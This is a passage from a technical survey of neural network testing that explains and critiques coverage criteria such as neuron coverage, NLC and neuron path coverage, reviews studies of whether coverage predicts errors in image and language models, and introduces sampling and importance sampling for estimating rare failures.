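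PyFair can also prove that a network is fair if it explores every path and encodes the decision exactly. It was tested on five networks whose weights on age had been set to zero, so that age could not affect their decisions. PyFair completed the proof for two of them within its 30-minute limit, one of them only two seconds before the limit. The weights alone show that these networks ignore age, so the failures on the other three show how quickly the number of paths becomes a problem. Combining two copies of a network makes this worse because it doubles the number of neurons.

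### Language models

As of October 2026, no published work appears to apply path-based test generation to a large language model. The larger transformer in Hong and colleagues' experiments has about 104,000 parameters, while a language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 75,000 times as large.

Text also makes the problem harder. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input into a list of numbers. A solver that treats those numbers as continuous can return a list that matches no token, as with the film-review network. If the solver has to choose among real tokens instead, it faces a discrete search over tens of thousands of options at each position. Replacing a word also often changes the meaning of a sentence, so a different answer may be correct.

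Researchers have instead used language models to help with concolic testing of ordinary programs. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) describes several such systems, including one that uses a language model to translate the path conditions of Python programs into a form that a solver can process. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) uses language models to guide the search through a program's paths.

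Concolixir, which is built on PyCT, uses a language model to generate new inputs when the solver fails or the search stops reaching new code. It then runs those inputs, so a bad suggestion wastes some time but can't produce a false result. This raised average line coverage by 8.6 to 17.0 percentage points across three groups of programs, and all the calls to the language model cost $1.63. These systems use the language model as part of a tool for testing ordinary code.

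## What neural coverage criteria count

Testers can rarely run every path through a program, so they try to cover its smaller parts instead. *Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that a test suite runs, and *branch coverage* is the share of branch outcomes that it takes. Ten independent "if" statements in a row make 1,024 paths, but two tests can cover all 20 branch outcomes. Some safety standards set minimum scores. According to *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018), a European standard for space software requires 100 per cent statement coverage at two levels of criticality.

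A stricter criterion, *MC/DC* (modified condition/decision coverage), is part of the guidance for the most critical avionics software. It applies to decisions with several conditions, and each condition must change the outcome while the others stay the same. Sun and colleagues give the example "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
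|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. Covering all the combinations would take eight tests instead of four, and the difference grows quickly with the number of conditions.

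Code coverage criteria are of little use for a neural network. In *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a single random input was enough for 100 per cent code coverage of most of the systems tested.

The direct counterpart of path coverage is one test for each activation pattern. Sun and colleagues call this *safety coverage* and consider it intractable. An ACAS Xu network has an estimated 20 billion regions, so 10,000 tests could cover at most 0.00005 per cent of them. Researchers therefore looked for smaller units to count.

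### Neurons above a threshold

Pei and colleagues count neurons, which they compare to the statements of a program. Let T be the test suite, N the number of neurons and φ(x, n) the output of neuron n on input x. *Neuron coverage* is

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with φ(x, n) > t for some x in T) / N.

The tester has to choose the threshold t. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, the random inputs that ran all the code typically covered less than 10 per cent of the neurons. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports that for a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) with t = 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone cover 100 per cent of its neurons, so no further test can raise the score.

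The comparison with program statements is also weaker than it looks. Pei and colleagues describe a network in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and which mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. Random testing will probably miss this failure because few images contain red noses. But tests can cover both neurons without a red nose, since an ordinary face activates the first and a red car activates the second.

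The two-neuron network from earlier has the same problem. The seed (0.6, 0.3) and the test (1, 0.981) together activate both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent with t = 0, but neither input fails. Even safety coverage could miss this network's bug, because both patterns that contain failures also contain inputs that pass.

### Ranges and rankings

Ma and colleagues use the training data to make finer distinctions. They run the network on the whole training set and record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, low and high. For *k-multisection coverage*, they divide the range from low to high into k equal sections and count how many sections the tests reach:

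KMNC(T) = (number of sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × N).

The tester chooses k, the number of sections per neuron. A test reaches at most one section per neuron, so full coverage takes at least k tests. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all single tests therefore have the same score, which makes the criterion useless for deciding which test to run first. Sun and colleagues define a stricter version, in which a neuron counts as covered only if the tests reach all of its sections.

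*Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the training range, on the assumption that they represent unusual cases. Each neuron has two targets, one above high and one below low:

NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above high + neurons pushed below low) / (2 × N).

The basic version of boundary coverage has no parameters to choose, although the result depends on the training set. In ReLU networks, many targets are impossible to reach. If a neuron was inactive on even one training input, its lowest training output is 0, and no test can push it lower. If this is true of every neuron, boundary coverage can't exceed 50 per cent. A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, avoids this by counting only the upper targets.

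*Top-k coverage* compares neurons within a layer instead of measuring them against fixed values:

TKNC(T) = (number of neurons among the k highest in their layer for some x in T) / N.

The tester again chooses k. *DeepGini* counts a neuron if its output is at least the kth highest in the layer. If only five neurons in a ReLU layer are active and k is 6, the sixth-highest output is 0, so all the inactive neurons tie at 0 and count as well.

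A related criterion, *top-k patterns*, counts the different combinations of top-k neurons that the tests produce. This is closer to counting paths, but the count can simply equal the number of tests. Yuan and colleagues found that, with k = 10, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images produced 10,000 new patterns on each of three networks.

### Pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues based *sign-sign coverage* on MC/DC. It treats a neuron j as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Two tests cover the pair (i, j) if

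- neuron i is active on one test and inactive on the other,
- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign, and
- neuron j also switches.

The score is the fraction of all such pairs that are covered. In the small network with first-layer neurons A, B and C and second-layer neuron D, the inputs (−1, 1) and (0.5, 1) cover the pair (A, D). A goes from −3 to 3 and D from −10 to 6.5, while B stays inactive and C stays active.

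Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches must have been active on one of the two tests. If the units are single neurons, the tester doesn't have to choose anything by hand for sign-sign coverage. Sun and colleagues also define three variants that count large changes in value as well as changes of sign, for which the tester must decide what counts as large. They required one value to be at least two or five times the other, and admit these choices were experimental.

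MC/DC isolates the effect of one condition by keeping all the others the same. Sign-sign coverage keeps only the signs of the other neurons the same, so it can attribute a change to the wrong neuron. Suppose neuron R's pre-activation is max(0, P) + max(0, Q) − 1. Between two tests, P rises from −0.01 to 0.01 and Q from 0.5 to 2, so R rises from −0.5 to 1.01 and switches on. This covers the pair (P, R), although the change in Q caused 1.5 of the 1.51 increase in R.

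### Distance from the training data

*Surprise coverage*, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, gives each test a single score based on how far its neuron outputs are from those of the training data. One version uses the ratio a/b, where a is the distance from the test to the nearest training input with the same label, and b is the distance from that training input to the nearest one with a different label. Other versions use an estimated probability density or the distance from the class average.

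The tester picks one or more layers to measure, an upper limit U and a number of buckets m. The buckets divide the range from 0 to U into equal intervals, and

SC(T) = (number of buckets that contain the score of some test) / m.

The criterion therefore counts ranges of scores rather than parts of the network. Two tests with equally unusual outputs fall into the same bucket even if completely different neurons produced those outputs.

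*Neuron path coverage*, from Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, applies the same idea to groups of important neurons:

1. Calculate how much each neuron contributed to the score of the predicted label. Xie and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network so that the contributions in every layer add up to it.
2. In each layer, take the neurons with the largest contributions until their total exceeds a fraction α of the score. These neurons form the input's *critical decision path*.
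3. Do this for all training inputs, sort them by predicted label, and divide each label's inputs into k clusters with similar critical neurons.
4. Describe each cluster by the neurons that are critical for more than a fraction β of its members.
5. Compare a new test with every cluster for its predicted label. In each layer, the similarity is the number of critical neurons they share divided by the number that are critical for either one.
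6. Divide the possible similarities, from 0 to 1, into m buckets, and count the buckets that the tests reach.

With c labels and L layers, the score is

SNPC(T) = (number of buckets reached) / (c × k × L × m).

A second version, ANPC, uses the distance between neuron values instead of the similarity. It has an upper limit U in addition to the four parameters α, β, k and m.

The critical neurons matter to the network's predictions. On a VGG16 classifier for CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, they made up about 18 per cent of each layer on average. Setting their outputs to zero changed the predicted label for every training image, whereas zeroing all the other neurons changed 0.1 per cent of the labels.

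But a critical decision path is not an activation pattern. Take a network whose score is v₁ + v₂, the sum of two ReLU outputs, again with α = 0.9:

| v₁ | v₂ | Activation pattern | Critical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | active, active | first |
| 0.1 | 3 | active, active | second |
| 3 | 0 | active, inactive | first |

The first two inputs share an activation pattern but have different critical neurons. The first and third have the same critical neuron but different activation patterns. A critical decision path therefore doesn't identify a linear region, and it gives a solver no path condition to negate.

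The criterion's formula counts buckets of similarity rather than critical decision paths, although Guo and colleagues describe the first version as the proportion of unique paths that a test suite exercises. If a cluster's critical neurons in some layer are {2, 3, 4}, then tests with critical neurons {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4} both have a similarity of 2/4 and fall into the same bucket.

Many buckets can also be impossible to reach. Xie and colleagues use 200 buckets for each layer and cluster, but in a layer of ten neurons, the similarity can take at most 32 values above zero. Tests can therefore cover at most 16 per cent of that layer's buckets.

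### Variance instead of counting

Yuan and colleagues object to dividing neuron outputs into categories and to treating neurons separately when their outputs depend on each other. Their criterion, *NeuraL Coverage* (NLC), measures how widely a layer's outputs vary across the test suite. For one neuron, it is the variance of the output, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

For several neurons, NLC also uses the *covariance* of each pair, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is large and positive if the two outputs tend to rise and fall together. If layer l has m_l neurons,

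NLC(T) = the sum over all layers l of (1/m_l²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where i and j run over the neurons in the layer, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. There are no parameters to choose.

A single neuron is enough to show how differently these criteria behave. Suppose its outputs on the training data range from 0 to 4, and four tests give 0.5, 1.5, 1.7 and 5. With k = 4, the sections are 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and a value on a border belongs to the higher section. The first test reaches the first section, the next two both reach the second, and the last lies outside the range. The mean of the four outputs is 2.175, so the variance is

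(1.675² + 0.675² + 0.475² + 2.825²) / 4 ≈ 2.87.

Now add a fifth test with an output of 2:

| Criterion | Four tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Four-section coverage | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Boundary coverage | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| NLC | 2.87 | 2.30 |

The new test reaches a new section, but it lies close to the mean, which lowers the variance. A drop like this can't happen with the other criteria, because adding a test never undoes the coverage of earlier tests.

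Yuan and colleagues deal with this by recording only increases, so the running score would stay at 2.87. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs 0.5 and 5 come first, their variance is 5.06. Adding the tests with outputs 1.5 and 1.7 lowers the variance but not the recorded score, so the same four tests score 5.06 instead of 2.87.

NLC also depends on the scale of a neuron's output. Doubling the weights and bias that feed into a ReLU neuron, and halving the weights on its output, leaves the network's function unchanged but quadruples the neuron's variance. Section and boundary coverage don't change, because the training range doubles too. NLC scores are therefore hard to compare between networks. Yuan and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 test images raised NLC by 1.03 on a ResNet and by 404 on a VGG16. They set no maximum for NLC and recommend only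 that developers try to raise it as far as they can.

### Computing the scores

Yuan and colleagues timed most of these criteria on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet with 26,570 neurons.

| Criterion | Unit | Chosen by hand | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | neuron | threshold t | 2.3 s |
| k-multisection | section of a neuron's range | k | 8.3 s |
| Boundary | side of a neuron's range | nothing | 2.4 s |
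| Top-k neurons | neuron | k | 3.6 s |
| Top-k patterns | combination of neurons | k | 431.5 s |
| Sign-sign | pair of neurons | nothing | not run |
| Surprise, density version | range of scores | layers, U, m | 37.3 s |
| Surprise, distance ratio | range of scores | layers, U, m | 432.5 s |
| Surprise, distance from class average | range of scores | layers, U, m | 14.3 s |
| Neuron path coverage | range of similarities or distances | α, β, k, m, sometimes U | not run |
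| NLC | none; measures variation | nothing | 4.4 s |

The distance-ratio version of surprise coverage is slow because it compares every test with all the training data. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, scoring one test suite took more than 12 hours. The version based on class averages is faster but needs a covariance matrix for each class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a ResNet with 27,560 neurons, those matrices would occupy about 3 terabytes at four bytes per number.

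Sign-sign coverage concerns pairs of tests, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs. Yuan and colleagues left it out because it was infeasible on networks of this size. They also left out neuron path coverage, partly because it requires access to the network's weights. Xie and colleagues report that the first version of neuron path coverage took 9 to 120 seconds for 1,000 tests, depending on the network, while neuron coverage took 0.7 to 30 seconds. These times exclude the initial analysis of the training data.

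The slowest time in the table is about 0.04 seconds per image, much less than Sun and colleagues needed to solve one linear program for a far smaller network. Speed matters more in fuzzing, where the tool has to score every changed image before deciding whether to keep it. Yuan and colleagues found that calculating coverage with the original code for the older criteria took over 80 per cent of the testing time. They rewrote the calculations as matrix operations, which made them more than 100 times faster.

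## Whether coverage tracks errors

Testers aim for high coverage because they assume it makes a test suite better. A better suite might expose more failures, expose failures with more distinct causes, or make the network more robust after retraining. These benefits don't always occur together. For example, a thousand slightly altered copies of one misread digit may produce a thousand failures with a single cause, and retraining on them may fix only that cause.

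A fair comparison also has to use suites of the same size. If a network mislabels 5 per cent of images, a random suite of 100 images will contain about five failures, and one of 1,000 about 50. The larger suite will usually have higher coverage too, because it has more tests. If the suites vary in size, coverage and failures will therefore rise together even if coverage itself doesn't help find failures.

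This problem also affects ordinary software. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five Java programs and counted how many planted faults each suite detected. Among suites of the same size, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the number of faults detected, and stricter coverage criteria predicted that number no better than simple ones. Neural coverage therefore needs only a fairly modest correlation with errors to match code coverage.

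### Early studies, 2019 to 2021

Most of the papers that introduced neural coverage criteria tested them with adversarial examples. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues argued that this made the criteria look better than they were. They found adversarial examples throughout the space that the criteria divide up, so a search for them will succeed almost anywhere, whether or not it raises coverage. With unaltered natural images, they found no significant correlation between a test suite's coverage and the number of images misclassified.

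In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked at robustness instead. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each one with three standard methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each method, for a total of 100 networks. For each network, they measured the coverage of the standard test images and the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an attacker has to change an image to change the network's classification.

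They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is less robust in nearly two-thirds of pairs.

The networks varied while the test images stayed the same, so this result shows that a network isn't more robust just because a standard set of images activates more of its neurons. It is weaker evidence against coverage than it sounds, because it doesn't compare a good test suite with a bad one.

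The retraining results are more relevant. For each retrained network, Dong and colleagues compared how much coverage rose when the adversarial examples were added to the test set with how much robustness rose after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any criterion, and a negative one between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. But they had only 42 retrained networks for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10, so they could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1 or 0.2.

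Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues modified standard adversarial attacks to also increase neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). The resulting test suites revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to favour some labels over others. One plausible reason is that requiring an attack to activate new neurons as well limits the changes it can make to fool the network. Shenao Yan and colleagues found in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020) that higher coverage didn't reliably go with a better network.

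These studies mostly counted failures or measured robustness. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to count distinct faults. They grouped misclassified images that had similar features and similar wrong answers, and treated each group as one fault. To check this, they retrained two networks on 85 per cent of a group and tested them on the rest. The retrained networks correctly labelled 67 and 69 per cent of the remaining images on average, but only 28 and 30 per cent of the images in other groups. The groups are therefore not arbitrary, although they aren't fully separate faults.

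They then drew 60 random samples of natural test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and compared each sample's coverage with the number of faults it revealed. They also measured *geometric diversity*, which doesn't require running the network under test. A separate, pre-trained network turns each image into a list of features, and geometric diversity is the volume these lists span. Near-copies of an image add almost nothing to this volume. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five correlations for four of the networks.

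| Network and images | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage | Boundary coverage | Top-k coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.36 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 | −0.22 to 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 | −0.30 to 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| LeNet-4, clothing images | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.22 |

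Boundary coverage is especially erratic. On LeNet-1, its correlation with faults is −0.30 for samples of 100 images and 0.32 for samples of 200.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated, which is slightly too strong. With 60 samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weaker ones. All 20 estimates for top-k coverage are positive or almost exactly zero, which suggests a weak positive relationship. Geometric diversity predicts faults better and more consistently than coverage, but still not well, since a correlation of about 0.3 explains only about a tenth of the variation in the samples' ranks.

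### Errors and noise in language models

All these studies used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage on transformer language models with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. The criteria they tested included neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong neuron activation coverage, NLC, and *causal coverage*, which counts the connections between neurons that the tests reveal through statistical dependence.

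Their main experiment separates the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. One set contained noise, meaning small changes that left the model's answer the same, and the other contained adversarial examples, which changed the answer. For example, when the model had to decide whether two questions were equivalent, misspelling "How" as "Htow" had no effect, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the answer.

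If coverage tracks errors, the adversarial examples should raise it much more than the noise does. The table gives the increases, in percentage points, for decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT-2 and LLaMA.

| Criterion | Noise added | Errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
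| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A tester who sees boundary coverage rise by 22 points therefore can't tell whether the new texts are errors or harmless misspellings.

Ren and colleagues report that, averaged across all criteria and model types, errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than noise did. They also give this figure as 0.28, and the 33 differences in their table average about 0.23. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, but the effect varies by criterion. Errors raised neuron coverage at the higher threshold by more than twice as much as noise did, and this difference and several others are statistically significant. Some criteria do respond to errors, but usually very little compared with how much they respond to new text of any kind.

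Even the small extra increase may not come from the errors. The two sets used similar kinds of changes, but an attack keeps changing a text until the model's answer is wrong. If the attacks made more changes per text than the noise did, that could explain some of the difference.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage can guide a search for failures. They started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The coverage-guided versions of the search kept any text that raised coverage and altered it again later.

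| Guidance | Adversarial examples out of 10,000 | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

Guiding the search with all three coverage criteria raises the success rate from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. This matches the figure in the paper's abstract, which is given as a per cent, but the introduction gives 3.35 per cent. A single criterion adds between 0.15 and 2.26 points. The combined search finds 29 per cent more adversarial examples, which would be a useful gain if coverage caused it.

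A simpler explanation is that the guided search alters some texts repeatedly, so the changes accumulate, whereas the baseline makes random changes to the original texts. A text with several changes is more likely to fool a model than a text with one, but its correct label is also more likely to have changed. The combined search keeps a text if any of the three scores rises, so it has the most opportunities to alter texts again. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of texts for further changes but choose them at random.

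The comparison also leaves out running time. At its success rate, random search would need about 2,870 more texts to find 2,045 adversarial examples. If measuring coverage takes up most of the 265 seconds, random search could match that number by processing 11 extra texts per second. A graphics card should manage this easily with a model the size of BERT (110 million parameters).

Ren and colleagues ran a similar experiment on translation and summarization. Random changes lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, by 7.11 per cent, and the combined guidance lowered it by 10.65 per cent. The comparison has the same problem, because changing an input more should also change the output more, even if the model handles the input correctly.

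### Why coverage misses errors

At a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 original texts already covered every neuron in BERT, so no added text could raise the score, even if it exposed an error. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowered coverage to 83 per cent, so whether a test suite looks complete can depend on the threshold.

**Ordinary inputs raise coverage too.** Strong neuron activation coverage counts the neurons whose outputs exceed the highest value in a baseline set. Suppose the baseline has N inputs, the test suite has n, and all of them come from the same distribution. For each neuron, the highest output is equally likely to come from any of the N + n inputs, so the chance that it comes from the test suite is

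n / (N + n).

We should expect the same coverage from ordinary tests. Ren and colleagues mention using samples of 1,000 and 5,000 texts. If they used 5,000 as the baseline, another 5,000 ordinary texts should cover about 50 per cent of the neurons, and 10,000 should cover about 67 per cent.

These predictions are close to the experimental results. In the classification experiments, the original 5,000 texts covered between 45 and 50 per cent of the neurons, and adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to between 62 and 70 per cent. The formula assumes independent inputs, but the altered texts depend on the originals, so the close match may be partly luck. It still shows that coverage can rise a lot without any unusual behaviour, just because the suite is large compared with the baseline.

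**Failures can lie in states that the tests have already covered.** One test per branch is useful in ordinary software if the inputs that take a branch tend to pass or fail together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for neural networks, where an adversarial example may activate the same neurons as the original image. In the earlier two-neuron network, two passing tests covered every neuron, although the network failed on some inputs. Finer divisions help only if they separate failures from correct answers, and Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout the divided space.

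**A fault usually isn't located in one neuron.** If an ordinary program has a bug on a particular line, a test can reveal it only by running that line. Statement coverage is therefore useful even if it correlates poorly with the number of faults found, because the tester can see which lines the suite has not run. The tester can read one of these lines and write an input to reach it.

A low neuron coverage score gives no comparable guarantee. A network's answer depends on many neurons and weights at once, so a test suite can reveal a serious error without ever activating a particular neuron. Inspecting that neuron usually doesn't tell the tester much either, since its intended function can't be read from its weights.

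A programmer can often fix a bug by changing one line, but retraining a network can change all its weights. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment, retraining on one group of misclassified images also corrected more than a quarter of the images in other groups. Dong and colleagues suggest that a retrained network may differ so much from the original that it is effectively a new one. If so, tests that covered the old network's weaknesses don't necessarily make the new one more robust.

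### Coverage as a measure of diversity

A defender of coverage could accept all this and say that coverage is meant to show how varied a test suite is, rather than how many failures it contains. Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They compared their 5,000 original texts with two suites of slightly altered copies of a small number of texts, one with 5,000 texts and one larger. They expected the original suite to score highest and the smaller suite of near-copies to score lowest.

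In the classification experiments, coverage ranked all three suites as expected in 26 of 33 cases. The original suite scored higher than the larger set of near-copies in 30 of the 33, so coverage isn't just a measure of suite size. In the text-generation experiments, the full ranking was correct in 18 of 22 cases. Boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and causal coverage ranked the suites correctly every time.

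Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded the opposite, that coverage doesn't reflect diversity in natural test sets. The two results are compatible because the studies compared very different suites. Ren and colleagues compared thousands of distinct texts with copies of a few, whereas Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared random samples from the same image collection, which were probably about equally diverse. Apparently, coverage can detect a suite full of near-copies but helps little in choosing between two reasonable suites.

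Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage reflects the balance between categories. They compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two categories. In 30 of 33 cases, coverage was lowest for the first set and highest for the third.

This relationship is real, but a tester doesn't need coverage to identify the balanced suite. The model had labelled every text in the experiment correctly, so counting the labels it assigned would have identified that suite every time. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose which texts people should label when there isn't enough money to label them all. That may work, but comparing the texts' features directly, as geometric diversity does for images, would be an obvious alternative to try first.

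### The dispute over NLC

NLC is a more serious attempt to measure variety, based on how neuron outputs vary together. It performed better than the older criteria in Yuan and colleagues' experiments on image networks. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) question both the measure and how Yuan and colleagues validated it. Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped create surprise coverage, a competitor to NLC, but others can check the paper's main objections independently.

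Because Yuan and colleagues record only increases in NLC, the score depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the same test images 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.8 to 4.2 per cent below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the difference was 7.5 to 10.4 per cent.

These are the extremes of 20 runs, so a typical difference is smaller. A tester can also get a repeatable score by always using the same order, but this doesn't help much when comparing two suites, because each still has an arbitrary order. Some effects researchers want to measure are no larger than the spread across these runs. When Ren and colleagues added adversarial examples to their texts for Llama-2, the increase-only version of NLC went from 0.660 to between 0.654 and 0.702, a change of −1 to +6 per cent.

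Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the NLC score in every case, because its outputs varied much more than those of earlier layers. NLC as used here therefore mostly measures how much the classifier's label scores vary, which a tester could measure without looking at the hidden neurons.

This may also explain why NLC behaves differently on different kinds of adversarial examples. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, adding adversarial texts lowered the original version of NLC in all 13 comparisons. Text attacks usually stop as soon as the model's answer changes, so many of the new texts probably had nearly tied label scores. Such texts would reduce the variance even though the model gets every one of them wrong.

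Kim and colleagues' other main objection is to the rankings that Yuan and colleagues used to judge the criteria. In one ranking, which Ren and colleagues later adapted, 10,000 real photographs count as more diverse than 100 photographs copied many times with random noise. Kim and colleagues argue that the copies may still be diverse as inputs to a network. They selected 100 images at random, made noisy copies and found that the average distribution of neuron outputs was very close to that of the full test set.

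This is a weak counterexample, because 100 well-chosen people can have the same average as a whole city even though the city contains more variety. Kim and colleagues are right that testers need to define diversity before ranking suites by it. But most testers would want a measure to score 10,000 different photographs higher than noisy copies of 100, so NLC's success on this comparison counts in its favour.

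Kim and colleagues have a stronger objection to another ranking. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the standard test images should score higher than images that an attack had altered without changing the network's answer. Of the criteria they tested, only NLC ranked them this way. Kim and colleagues reply that the altered images are useful tests because they lie closer to the point where the network changes its answer. To test this, they used DeepCrime, a tool that plants mistakes developers commonly make, to create 101 faulty versions of a network. The standard images exposed 44 of the faulty versions and the altered images exposed 46.

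A difference of two is too small to show that altered images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they are clearly worse, and therefore the claim that a good criterion must score them lower. Kim and colleagues don't dispute the design of Yuan and colleagues' other main experiment, which used NLC to guide test generation. They accept that NLC could be useful for this purpose, where it matters less that the score has no maximum.

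Kim and colleagues suggest replacing NLC's sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the neuron outputs occupy. This resembles geometric diversity. The determinant takes a lot of computation, and it is zero unless there are more tests than neurons in the layer. A single neuron that is inactive on every test also makes it zero. They acknowledge that adding tests could still lower the score.

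Kim and colleagues' more useful proposal is to compare coverage criteria by the faults that test suites detect, as Inozemtseva and Holmes did for Java programs, instead of assuming which suites are better. They would prefer to use real faults from neural network development, but nobody has yet built a comprehensive collection, so they recommend planting artificial faults until one exists.

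## Finding and estimating rare failures by sampling

Coverage is at best an indirect sign of errors. By sampling inputs, a tester can count errors directly, and a few short formulas give the number of tests needed.

### How far plain sampling goes

Suppose each input drawn from the stated distribution fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small.

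The first failure takes 1/p draws on average, but the number varies a lot. A tester who makes 1/p draws still has a chance of about e^(−1), or 37 per cent, of seeing no failure. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in n draws, e^(−np) must equal 0.05, so n is (ln 20)/p, or about 3/p.

By the same calculation, if p were above 3/n, the chance of n passes in a row would be below 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failures in n draws can therefore put p below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

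Estimating the failure probability p takes far more draws than finding one failure. The share of failures among n draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(np) when p is small, so a relative error of 10 per cent requires enough draws to see about 100 failures (np = 100).

| Aim | Draws needed | If p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| See a first failure, on average | 1/p | 1 million |
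| Have a 95% chance of seeing one | 3/p | 3 million |
| Estimate p with a 10% relative error | 100/p | 100 million |

If a system passes a million tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure probability p is below about 3 in a million. At that rate, it could still fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses.

Each test takes more computation on a larger network, but the number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many neurons the network has or how many inputs are possible. This is a great advantage over path search, where the number of paths can grow exponentially.

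The two-neuron network from earlier fails in a small area near the corner (1, 1). If both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of failure is p ≈ 0.000112. Plain sampling would take about 8,900 draws on average to find a failure and about 890,000 to estimate p within 10 per cent.

### Importance sampling

A tester can save draws by sampling more often where failures are likely and then correcting for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the stated distribution, and Q(x) its probability under the *proposal distribution* that the tester actually samples from. The estimate from n draws is

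p̂ = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ)·P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The ratio P/Q is the *weight* of the input. If the proposal makes an input 100 times as likely as it should be, a failure there counts only one-hundredth. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every failure that P can. For continuous inputs, P and Q are densities.

For the two-neuron network, let Q be uniform over the square where both inputs are at least 0.98. This square is 1/2,500 of the input space, so every failure has a weight of 0.0004. About 28 per cent of the draws fail, and 0.28 × 0.0004 gives the correct failure probability, 0.000112. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 260 draws instead of 890,000. The square contains every failure because the network fails only when its second neuron is active, which happens only inside the square.

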